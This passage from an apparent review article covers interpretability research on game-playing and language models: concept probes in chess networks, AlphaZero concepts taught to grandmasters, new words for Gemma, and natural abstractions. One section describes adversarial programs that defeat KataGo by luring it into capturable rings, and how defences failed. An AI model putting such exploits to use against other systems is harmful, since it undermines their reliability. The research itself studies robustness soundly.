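Chess networks can also look ahead without a search procedure. Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) showed this in Leela, using puzzles that the network solves but that are hard to solve without considering later moves. Their criteria yield 23,601 positions. They altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, and copied the resulting activations into the network's processing of the original position, one square at a time. Changing the activations on the square where the player would move after the opponent's reply had an unusually large effect on the choice of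 the first move. They also found a component that passes information from that square to the destination of the first move. Blocking this single connection made the network noticeably less likely to choose the right move.

As described earlier, Sandmann and colleagues found the same look-ahead in puzzles where Leela's last layers override the solution in favour of safer play. They also ran the search that produces Leela's training data on these puzzles. On average, the search put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the training procedure would have rewarded the solution. Leela probably extended a bias that suits ordinary games to positions where it fails.

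Lin and colleagues traced individual decisions in a newer version of Leela. They trained sparse networks to reproduce what each part of Leela computes, then changed the resulting features one by one. In one position, White can give checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. Leela gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to another move, a pawn capture. Some of the reasons would be familiar to any chess player. One feature, which marks the squares that an enemy rook defends, was inactive on h7. When the researchers activated it there, as if the rook protected the pawn, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3%.

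The feature for White's own pawn on g2 had a much less sensible influence. The pawn has no part in the checkmate, yet switching the feature off raised the probability of the winning move to 90.6%. Lin and colleagues suggest that Leela overrates defensive considerations connected with this pawn. The features could all be described in human terms, but a competent player would not combine them this way.

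Two other networks learned to predict the moves of human players. One of them, Maia-3, uses a design introduced in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) that processes each square separately, which makes it easier to see where on the board a feature is active. Many of Maia-3's features correspond to tactics such as pins and forks (attacks on two pieces at once), and are most active on the squares involved. Monroe and colleagues displayed the first 20 features from each layer instead of choosing the clearest, but they describe this analysis as preliminary. Maia-3's human concepts are less surprising than AlphaZero's because it learned from human games.

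The older Maia-2 is more informative about the difference between having a concept and using it. It takes the players' ratings as an input and imitates weak or strong play accordingly. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, selected positions in which it blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. Probes for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate at every rating. The concepts were therefore just as decodable when the network played badly. Jiao and colleagues then amplified the features most closely associated with the relevant concept:

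| Change to Maia-2, at ratings below 1200 | Best move chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 14.4% |
| Amplify random features | 16.3% |
| Amplify features for the relevant concept | 42.7% |
| Retrain only the output layer | 82.8% |

The gain over random features is good evidence that these features can influence the choice of move. The last row shows that the activations contained most of the information needed to find the best move, even when the network blundered. Someone who probed Maia-2 only at low ratings might have credited it with an understanding that its play did not reflect.

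### Chess960: abstract concepts or memorised patterns?

A network could score well on a probe for centre control because it represents control of the centre, or because it recognises arrangements of pieces that usually come with it. Chess960 helps separate these possibilities because it shuffles the starting position, which makes memorised openings useless but keeps the strategic principles.

Lomasov and colleagues had strong players label 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each of six concepts. For ordinary chess, they used an existing collection of 1,500 labelled positions. They fitted three kinds of probe to four of the network's eighteen layers. When they moved from ordinary chess to Chess960 without refitting the probes, accuracy fell for all six concepts:

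| Concept (sparse probes) | Ordinary chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |
| Advance of the f, g or h pawn | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Advance of the a, b or c pawn | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% |

The paper summarises the drop in accuracy as 10–20%, but across all three kinds of probe it ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points. If the network had only memorised familiar arrangements, one would expect accuracy to fall to about 50%, the level of guessing, but with the sparse probes it stayed well above that. The drop was smallest for centre control, whose squares are the same in both versions of the game. These figures suggest that the network's concepts are at least partly abstract. The small samples and the network's weak play at Chess960 make it harder to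 tell how much the concepts also depend on familiar positions.

Depth made a larger difference. For one concept, pawn play in the centre, accuracy on Chess960 fell from 75% at layer 2 to below 50% at layer 15. In Go, by contrast, Tomlin and colleagues could predict commentators' terms best from the later layers. Perhaps concepts that can be read almost directly off the board fade in later layers as the network selects a move, while more abstract ones take more layers to compute. Lomasov and colleagues report no results for an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy in the early layers is due to learning.

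### Go: did the networks know when a group was safe?

The strongest evidence that a network's concept can differ from the human one comes from games against KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat KataGo, using about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training took. The attacker loses to amateurs, but it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any person. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

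It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which it then surrounds and captures. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program. Others have since used it to beat several more programs, including ELF OpenGo.

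Human players judge whether a group is safe by the empty points around it and whether it can form two eyes, and the same reasoning applies to a ring as to any other shape. KataGo's judgement must agree with theirs on ordinary positions, because it plays so well, but it fails badly on rings. It therefore seems to have learned something that matches the human concept in the positions that self-play produces but not everywhere. Alternatively, it may have the right concept but miscalculate when a group is long and circular. Wang and colleagues compared positions that differ by a single stone, which completes or breaks the ring. The activations differed clearly in a few places at layer 26, with no comparable pattern in earlier layers. The network therefore responds to the ring, but this comparison doesn't show whether its concept or its calculation is at fault.

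Attempts at a repair are more revealing. KataGo's developers began to start a small share of its practice games, 0.08%, from ring positions. The original attacker then almost stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence again and added two of their own:

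- **Practice on ring positions.** A new attacker won 56% of games against the version of KataGo from May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The defended program beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, but another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move.
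- **A different type of network.** Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer. Ring attacks beat that too, so the convolutional design is not the cause.

Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, with a different size or different stones inside it. People find these differences slight and can defend against each variation about as easily as the last, but the networks had to learn the variations almost one by one. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily. They infer this from the programs' play, not their activations. Still, if the programs were only calculating badly, practice on some rings should have helped more with others. The better explanation is that the networks learned a narrower concept than the human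 one.

This weakens the probe results for Go in particular. Tomlin and colleagues could read eyes, ladders and other patterns almost perfectly from networks including ELF OpenGo. But people have beaten ELF OpenGo with ring attacks, and it often mishandled ladders, which are long chases that beginners learn to read. A probe that scores well on ordinary games does not show that the concept will hold in other positions, whether a skilled opponent forces them or they arise by chance.

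Programs may also learn different concepts from humans because they are trained for different goals. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined programs trained to save a group of stones in as few moves as possible. In one textbook problem, a program saved the group but kept less territory than it could have, which is a failure by the book's standard. In another, the programs found a valid first move that was missing from the book's solution.

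### Which concepts recur from game to game?

A few concepts turned up in more than one game, though the evidence for them varies in strength:

| Concept | Games | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Chess, Go | Interventions in chess, probes in Go |
| Connection | Hex, Go | Tests of play in Hex, probes in Go |
| Look-ahead | Chess, Sokoban | Interventions in both |
| Layout of the board | Othello, Hex | Interventions in Othello, first-layer weights in Hex |

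Other concepts belong to a single game. King safety and the bishop pair require chess pieces, ko depends on the capturing rules of Go, and Othello's flips have no counterpart in the other games. Ladders fall in between, since they take similar forms in Hex and Go.

In all of these games, researchers found at least some concepts that people use or can readily understand. There is much less reason to think that networks trained on different games learn the same concept. People call both an attack on a queen and an atari a "threat", but none of these studies compared the two representations. The studies also cover only board games and puzzles with fixed rules and a complete view of the position, where threats and look-ahead are useful to almost any strong player.

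## Do superhuman systems hold concepts that people lack?

A program can beat every human player without having any concept that people lack, because it may just calculate further ahead. Schut and colleagues distinguish raw computing power from two other possible sources of superhuman ability: new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that people don't have. They call both superhuman knowledge, so they count an old idea as superhuman if AlphaZero applies it where no person would. Their best-known example is move 37 of the second Go game between DeepMind's program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's move surprised both Lee and the commentators, but we can't tell from the move alone whether a new concept or a long calculation produced it.

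Probes like those of McGrath and colleagues can't settle whether superhuman systems hold concepts that people lack, because they find only concepts that researchers have already named. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, preprint 2023) describes a way to extract concepts without naming them first and a test of whether people can learn them.

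### From search to concept

Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in AlphaZero's activations. They find these directions using the choices AlphaZero makes during its search. They start with positions from AlphaZero's games where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, prefer different moves. The right move in these positions probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training.

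For each position, the search produces a chosen line of play, with the best moves for both sides, and other lines that it explored and rejected. Schut and colleagues ignored rejected lines that the search rated about as highly as the chosen one, because there may be no particular reason for preferring one over the other. For the rest, they solved

minimise Σ|vᵢ|, such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

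*z⁺(t)* stands for the activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, and *z⁻(t)* for those after *t* moves of a rejected line. Each position in the chosen line must score at least as high on the vector as its counterpart in the rejected line. A vector of zeros would satisfy this constraint as written, so the calculation needs some positive margin. Minimising the sum sets most of the entries to zero and keeps only those needed to tell the lines apart.

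Many different vectors can separate a single pair of lines. To narrow them down, the researchers added rejected lines that branch off from the chosen line at later moves, each adding further conditions. They also ran the calculation with the inequality reversed, which finds plans meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece.

Schut and colleagues then looked for other positions in which the chosen and rejected lines satisfy the same conditions. These positions, called prototypes, serve as examples of the concept. In one of them, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack an exposed king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and regroups on the other side of the board. They describe the concept roughly as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and warn that any such label oversimplifies.

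### The filters for teachability and novelty

A vector that separates a few lines of play could be a coincidence, or could apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only concepts that they could teach to a weaker network. As the student, they used a copy of AlphaZero from earlier in its training, and compared its moves on the prototypes with those of the fully trained network:

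overlap = positions where both prefer the same move / all positions

As the student, the researchers chose the latest copy of the network with an overlap below 0.2, which had learned chess but apparently not the concept. They trained it to match the full network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then tested it on the others. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, students reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. With students chosen this way, the researchers discarded 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

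As a control, other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and they improved less. However, the students trained on prototypes also did better than the controls when tested on random positions. The prototypes may therefore be better training material in general, in which case only part of the gain comes from the specific concept.

The second filter is for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran AlphaZero's network on positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, and calculated the main directions in each set of activations. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from *k* directions of either set:

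novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

A concept passed if the result was positive for every value of *k* tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had survived the first one, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

### How much does AlphaZero's play contain that human play does not?

The same two sets of activations can also be compared by rank, which is the number of independent directions needed to reproduce all the activations in a set. At layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body, the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, out of a possible 16,384. In the layer that produces the move probabilities, it was 6,771 for AlphaZero's games and 6,544 for the human games.

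At least 412 independent directions at layer 19 therefore occur in AlphaZero's games but not in the human ones. The raw inputs have nearly the same rank, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human games, which gives no sign that AlphaZero's games simply contain a wider variety of positions. This is a crude check, since two sets of positions can have the same rank and still contain very different arrangements of pieces.

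Schut and colleagues treat rank as an informal proxy for the number of concepts. But rank is the number of independent directions, and some directions may have no effect on play, while one concept may involve several directions. The human games could also contain directions that are missing from AlphaZero's games.

A more basic limitation is that both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so comparing them shows how the network responds to positions that people reach but doesn't measure what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely arises in human games because opponents know how to prevent it. The novelty filter has the same weakness, so only a test with people can show whether a concept is new to them.

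### Teaching four world champions

Schut and colleagues gave the concepts to four grandmasters, all former or current world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, different for each player, in three phases:

1. The grandmaster solved four puzzles per concept, each a position in which to find the best continuation.
2. The grandmaster studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's solutions.
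3. The grandmaster solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

The players never saw a name or description of a concept, or learned which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

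A single puzzle changes a player's score by six to eight percentage points, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The preprint reported that player's final score as 44%, which corresponds to 7 of 16 puzzles. The published version lists 15 puzzles but still reports a gain of six points, which fits the earlier count of 16.

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Five of the 11 additional correct answers came from the first grandmaster. The other three players went from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

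Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. But that standard error can't be right if the gains are whole numbers of puzzles. Thirteen whole-number changes that add up to 11, with eight increases and two decreases, have a standard error of at least 0.32, so the average gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. That may still be statistically significant, but it is much weaker evidence.

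### A concept that a grandmaster learned, and one that a grandmaster did not

For one concept, a grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of the first four, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, where it provokes Black into advancing a pawn to attack it, and only then retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king's defences, though the detour seems to achieve little. Four moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

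In another puzzle for this concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice directly in front of its own king. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the queen move useful but the pawn advance "not natural".

Schut and colleagues say that the concept seems to use tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for long-term ends, often to improve the placement of one's own pieces, though they say it is not immediately clear what the two examples have in common. They compared the concept's vector with those of human-labelled concepts and found links to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. Chess players have long known about space, recaptures, provoked weaknesses and sacrifices, but the way AlphaZero combined them, and the circumstances in which it did so, surprised the grandmaster.

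The preprint also discusses a concept that prioritizes space over material, which a player did not learn. Strong players know that space can be worth a pawn or more, so the player presumably had trouble judging when it is. For both concepts, AlphaZero may differ from people more in when it applies ideas than in which ideas it has. Schut and colleagues similarly suggest that human players have fixed expectations about which concepts matter in a position, whereas AlphaZero puts less weight on material and switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

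These descriptions also may not capture what the network computes. Barez and colleagues warn that an explanation can be intuitive and fit all external observations without fully representing the internal computation. Here, people based the descriptions on examples, which might have something else in common.

### Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

The experiment had no control group. When Schut and colleagues taught networks, they compared the prototypes with random positions from AlphaZero's games, but no grandmaster studied random positions. We therefore don't know whether studying any 12 of AlphaZero's surprising moves would have helped as much. A player who has just seen AlphaZero reject the obvious move 12 times may start to look for less obvious ones. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but argue that world champions are harder to influence this way because they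 are used to searching for hidden ideas. That is plausible, but the first grandmaster's rise from zero to five is also about what we would expect if the player had realised that the puzzles called for less obvious moves.

The players also solved different puzzles before and after the lesson, because they could have remembered the answers to repeated ones. The puzzles were assigned to the two phases at random, so neither set should be harder on average. But with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one or two easier ones could account for the whole improvement on that concept.

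Using AlphaZero's move as the correct answer is also a problem. AlphaZero is much stronger than the players, so its move is probably good, but a different move may be just as good. A player can also find the right move for the wrong reason. The players wrote down their thoughts, which could help show whether they had understood the plan, but Schut and colleagues have withheld the individual solutions for privacy reasons. Because AlphaZero isn't public, others can't generate new puzzles for the same concepts, but they can use the published puzzles to run a larger study with a control group.

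The abstract of *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* describes the human study as preliminary and the result as a proof of concept, which seems right. The lessons probably helped the grandmasters predict AlphaZero's moves, but it is less clear that the grandmasters learned thirteen, or even eight, distinct concepts.

A case from Go has a clearer measure of success, because winning doesn't depend on agreeing with a machine about the best move. The expert who learned the ring attack went on to beat KataGo in most games without a computer's help, so there is little doubt that they had learned something useful. But the attack came from a program trained to beat KataGo, not from concepts extracted from a network's activations, and anyone who plays Go can understand it once they have seen it.

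### Why the study cannot count unteachable concepts

The grandmasters saw only concepts that a weaker network had already learned from examples, so their results don't show whether people could learn most of AlphaZero's concepts. Suppose AlphaZero has 100 concepts that can be taught this way, and either ten or ten thousand that can't. The filter would discard the unteachable ones in both cases, and the grandmasters would get the same puzzles and the same scores.

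The 97.6% of candidates that dropped out isn't an estimate of the unteachable share either. Some may have been concepts the student already knew, some may have been coincidences that applied to a single position, and some may have been real concepts the student couldn't learn. The published paper doesn't give the number of each kind. The method also looks only for sparse vectors, so it would miss any concept that the network represents in a more complicated form.

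A concept that can be taught to a network can't necessarily be taught to people. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero with the same architecture and board encoding, and it could learn by adjusting millions of weights. People might fail to learn a concept that such a network learns easily, or might learn one that it doesn't, for example because someone can explain the idea to them.

A study that identifies machine-specific concepts by teaching them to people can't establish that a concept is beyond human reach. If the teaching works, people can learn the concept. If it fails, the concept may be beyond them, but the lesson may also have been bad or the vector meaningless.

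### New words for machine concepts

Grandmasters could learn from examples alone because they are exceptionally good at seeing patterns in chess positions. In other fields, people may need a way to talk about what a network has learned. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes inventing new words for machine concepts.

The proposal assumes that people and machines divide up the world differently, which the paper illustrates but doesn't try to prove. Its best argument for new words is that familiar ones encourage researchers to see what they expect. In 2017, OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a unit in a language network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would rather call the network's concept *sentiment* with a subscript M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from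 the human concept in ways nobody has examined. A similar reminder could be useful for AlphaZero's "threats", which matched Stockfish's definition less well as the program improved.

One objection to coining new words is that people can use existing ones to describe an unfamiliar concept at length. Hewitt and colleagues reply that long descriptions are impractical. Without the word "house", people would have to explain what a house is every time they mentioned one. This is a good reason to coin words, but it implies that people may be able to understand a concept before they have a word for it. English speakers, for example, can easily see the difference between the two blues for which Russian has separate basic words. The paper's title is therefore stronger than its argument, which mostly supports the claim that new words would make machine concepts easier to discuss.

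Hewitt and colleagues also tried the idea on Gemma, a Google language model. Language models represent each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers. The researchers added a new word to Gemma's vocabulary and adjusted only that word's numbers until prompts containing it produced the kind of answer they wanted.

Two of the three experiments taught Gemma human concepts. In one, a word made Gemma much more likely to write answers of a requested length. In the other, a word made its answers more varied when it had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without that word, it nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number even after 100 guesses.

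The third experiment went in the other direction. Gemma rated several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a word to capture the difference between the highest- and lowest-rated ones. When they asked for an answer that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma rated the result 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. One sample "extremely" good answer was effusive, while an "extremely not" good one refused to give a recipe for tiramisu. The word revealed something about how Gemma rates answers, but people can easily understand a preference for effusive answers over refusals.

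A follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, came closer to finding something alien. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a word that made a newer version of Gemma answer in a single sentence, then asked the model for synonyms, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also shortened answers from another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Another suggestion, "statement", shortened Gemma's answers even more, though its connection with a single sentence is easier to see. Gemma's synonyms for words trained on other concepts had weaker effects. For example, asking for an "unrivaled" answer produced about a quarter of the flattery in the examples used to train a word for flattery.

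Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The connection between the word and the behaviour is strange, but the behaviours themselves, brevity and flattery, are ordinary human concepts. Even the connection is not completely baffling for "lack", because a reader might guess that a "lack" answer leaves things out.

Another of their experiments offers a better candidate for a concept that people lack. They trained a new word to mean answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when prompted with the word, but 28% when given a handful of examples instead. People can state this concept in a sentence, but they would probably struggle to recognise new cases. The experiment tested only models, so we don't know whether people could learn to. The result also doesn't show that Gemini has a representation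 of the concept, because the researchers defined it by Gemini's outputs.

### Xeno-interpretability

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, consider a more radical possibility, that language models use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept at all. They write *M* for all the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and *H* for those that people can relate to their own concepts. What remains is

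X = M \ H

and the members of *X* are "xeno-representations". The definition is deliberately stricter than novelty. A mermaid is an unfamiliar creature but an easy concept, because people already understand its human half and its fish half. A scientific idea that nobody would have thought of isn't a xeno-representation either, if people understand it once they hear it. AlphaZero's detour with the bishop would fail the test for the same reason.

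Their main theoretical argument is that there are more possible distinctions than possible descriptions. A distinction divides a network's internal states into those that have some property and those that don't. If there are infinitely many states, there are uncountably many ways to divide them. But there are only countably many finite descriptions, whether in English, mathematics or computer code, so most of the divisions have no description. Real networks have a finite number *N* of states, which gives 2ᴺ possible divisions. Each division can then be described in principle by listing the states that have the property, but most of these lists would be far too long to use.

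The mathematics is correct, but it applies to almost anything. A row of ten light switches has 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible divisions of those states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, but this doesn't show that light switches have concepts beyond human understanding. The answer depends on which divisions a trained network uses, and Pierucci and colleagues agree that this is an empirical question. Training may well favour distinctions that people can describe, especially in language models, which learn mostly from human writing.

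A second argument tries to explain why, if networks can represent so many things, researchers keep finding familiar concepts in them. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of extraterrestrial life in such a large universe. Their answer is that researchers have mostly looked for familiar concepts. Probes need human labels, and researchers tend to count even methods that work without labels as successful when people can name the results. This criticism is fair, and it means we can't infer much about how many other concepts there are from a long list of human concepts found in networks. But it only explains why researchers might have missed xeno-representations, and gives no positive reason to believe they exist.

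The paper reports no experiments that found a xeno-representation, and its examples are hypothetical. One imagined feature makes distant words more likely to share a letter, which would be odd but easy to describe. Another would draw the activations for unrelated inputs towards the same state for no identifiable reason. Pierucci and colleagues also discuss real cases in which a model's stated reasoning may not have matched its internal state, but say that these aren't evidence of xeno-representations.

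Research on programs that learn to cooperate is somewhat more relevant. Satwik Kottur and colleagues found that such programs can develop signals that work almost perfectly for the task but are hard for people to interpret. These signals may still stand for familiar things. To show that the programs have concepts people lack, one would need to know what the signals mean, or at least rule out familiar meanings.

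To look for xeno-representations, Pierucci and colleagues propose that researchers first find a structure in the activations that recurs reliably across many inputs. Researchers would then change the structure and check, on new data and against random changes of the same size, that this has a specific effect on what the model does. They would try to interpret the structure only after that. If the structure and its effects stay stable while every interpretation fails or keeps changing, it becomes a candidate xeno-representation.

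The first two steps are good practice for any claim about a network's concepts. The last step is much less reliable, since attempts to interpret a network can fail because nobody has thought of the right interpretation. For example, Othello-GPT's way of representing the board could have looked alien until researchers relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", a distinction every Othello player makes.

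## Why might different learners arrive at the same concepts?

Even if we find human concepts in many networks, we can't predict whether the next one will have them unless we know why learners would arrive at the same concepts. Researchers have looked for the reason in the structure of the world, the pressures on the learner, the variety of its training data and its level of ability.

### Natural abstractions

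An abstraction is a summary that leaves out most details of a thing but keeps what matters for predicting it. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, thinks that some abstractions are natural, meaning that a wide variety of learners will come to use them. His natural abstraction hypothesis makes three claims:

1. Small summaries of physical systems capture most of what matters about them from a distance.
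2. Many kinds of learner use approximately the same summaries.
3. People use these summaries too, as the concepts of everyday thought and language.

One can accept the first claim and reject the others. There might be many good summaries of the world, and different learners might use different ones. Or machines might agree with each other on summaries that people don't use.

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review and critique of Wentworth's work, illustrates the reasoning with a mouse fleeing a cat. The movements of the cat's individual hairs get lost in noise before they can predictably affect the mouse, but the cat's position and direction matter a great deal. Any animal or program that has to predict the cat will therefore need something like those two concepts. Information that survives over a distance also tends to be present in many places. For example, one can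 estimate how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of it, but one cannot determine a single atom's exact velocity from a distant patch.

The hypothesis also implies that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. A learner could track a gear's speed and temperature, or it could track any of infinitely many weighted sums of the two. Wentworth expects learners to use speed and temperature. If he is wrong, a network might hold all the information people have about gears without having any feature a person could name.

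Chan and colleagues cite AlphaZero's chess concepts as evidence for the hypothesis. But AlphaZero is one program, and its concepts could resemble human ones for other reasons.

### The natural latents theorem

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) contains the clearest mathematical result in this line of work. A latent is a variable that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it observes, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two observations, *X₁* and *X₂*, but explain them with different latents. The result gives conditions under which Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses.

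Alice's latent, *Λ*, has to meet two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that someone who knows *Λ* learns nothing more about *X₂* from *X₁*. Redundancy means that either *X₁* or *X₂* alone is enough to work out *Λ*. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that meets both conditions natural. Assuming that Bob's latent also mediates, they prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her latent is natural.

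If Alice's latent is natural, it can be worked out from either observation, so it is part of what the observations have in common. Bob's latent accounts for everything they have in common, so it must determine Alice's. Conversely, if Alice's latent is a function of any mediating latent Bob might use, it must be a function of *X₁* and also of *X₂*, since each of them trivially mediates. This is the redundancy condition.

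For example, suppose a factory makes two types of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. Alice and Bob see two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin, and Alice's latent is the coin's type. Once she knows the type, seeing the first batch doesn't help her predict the second. She can also identify the type almost with certainty from either batch alone, because one type gives about 900 heads and the other about 100. Her latent is therefore natural, to a very close approximation. Bob's latent may instead be the coin's exact shape, but if the shape explains everything the two batches have in common, one can work out the type from it.

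The theorem also covers approximate cases, with a limit on the error. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and ask which side comes up more often in a batch of 1,000 flips. Two batches nearly always give the same answer unless the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who has seen one batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty left about the majority in the other, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair toss. The majority isn't a full natural latent, because a 60% coin and a 90% coin have the same majority, but this half of the theorem needs only redundancy. It implies that someone who knows the bias has, on average, at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty left about the majority.

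### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem allows Bob's latent to be the raw data, so Bob may have all the information in Alice's concept without having the concept in a form that he, or anyone inspecting him, could use. For example, a list of 1,000 flips determines the type of the coin even if Bob has never thought about types. Similarly, a description of a chessboard determines whether there is a threat, but having the description is not the same as having the concept of a threat.

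Chan and colleagues had already made this criticism of Wentworth's earlier results, using the example of a code that is easy to apply but practically impossible to reverse. The coded message contains all the information in the original but is useless to a reader. Wentworth agreed and said he was working on the problem. Wentworth and Lorell also acknowledge that two learners would still have to find out which of their words refer to the same latents.

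The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is also a serious limitation when Bob is superhuman, because a system that outperforms people often does so by predicting something better than they do. Alice and Bob don't have to agree about everything, but the guarantee covers only the observations they agree about. It therefore doesn't establish whether people could translate the concepts behind a machine's better predictions, which are the concepts they would most like to understand.

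Many observations have no natural latent. For an exact one to exist, the observations must share some quantity and be otherwise independent. The temperature of a gas comes close, because two separate portions of the gas have the same temperature and little else in common. Chess concepts are a less clear case. If the observations are two positions ten moves apart, one can often guess the material balance from either, but a threat of checkmate may be gone after one move. AlphaZero's network represents both material balance and checkmate threats, so natural latents between positions ten moves apart can't fully explain which concepts it learns.

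Chan and colleagues also object that a different choice of observations might give a different answer. They imagine two particles that are either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. Each particle's position then reveals which side the other is on, so this information is redundant. But one can also describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and in this example those two quantities share no information. Wentworth replied that physics gives a reason to prefer one way of dividing up the world, because things mainly affect what is near them. That may answer the objection for gears and gases, but physicists do use centres of mass, and it is even less obvious how to divide up an English sentence or a legal argument. The 2025 theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the division.

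Chan and colleagues also pointed out that the earlier theorems dealt with infinite distances, at which even the speed of a gear stops mattering. The 2025 theorem fixes this because it applies to two ordinary observations and quantifies the error. It doesn't prove that training leads learners to natural abstractions, and the lack of such a proof was the largest gap Chan and colleagues identified. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect that training does lead there. A natural latent is the smallest summary that still mediates between the observations, so a learner with limited capacity would tend to use it. It can also be recovered from any one of the observations, so it would suit a learner with some unreliable inputs.

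These reasons are plausible, but experiments would have to confirm them. In 2021, Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* announced a project to test them. Two years later, Chan and colleagues worried that there had been no major tests. Wentworth mentioned some simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and said he was still working out exactly what to measure.

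### Does the agreement come from the world or from the learners?

Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that when learners share abstractions, it is almost entirely because they are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, however long it observes a colourful world. Goals matter too. Harwood imagines a grid of 6 × 6 pixels that a program can turn black or white one at a time. One program scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. Another scores points for white pixels around the edge and black pixels in the middle. Even if the programs are otherwise identical, the first will probably learn to distinguish top from bottom, and the second edge from middle. A program with enough memory might learn neither distinction, because it could store a separate instruction for every pixel.

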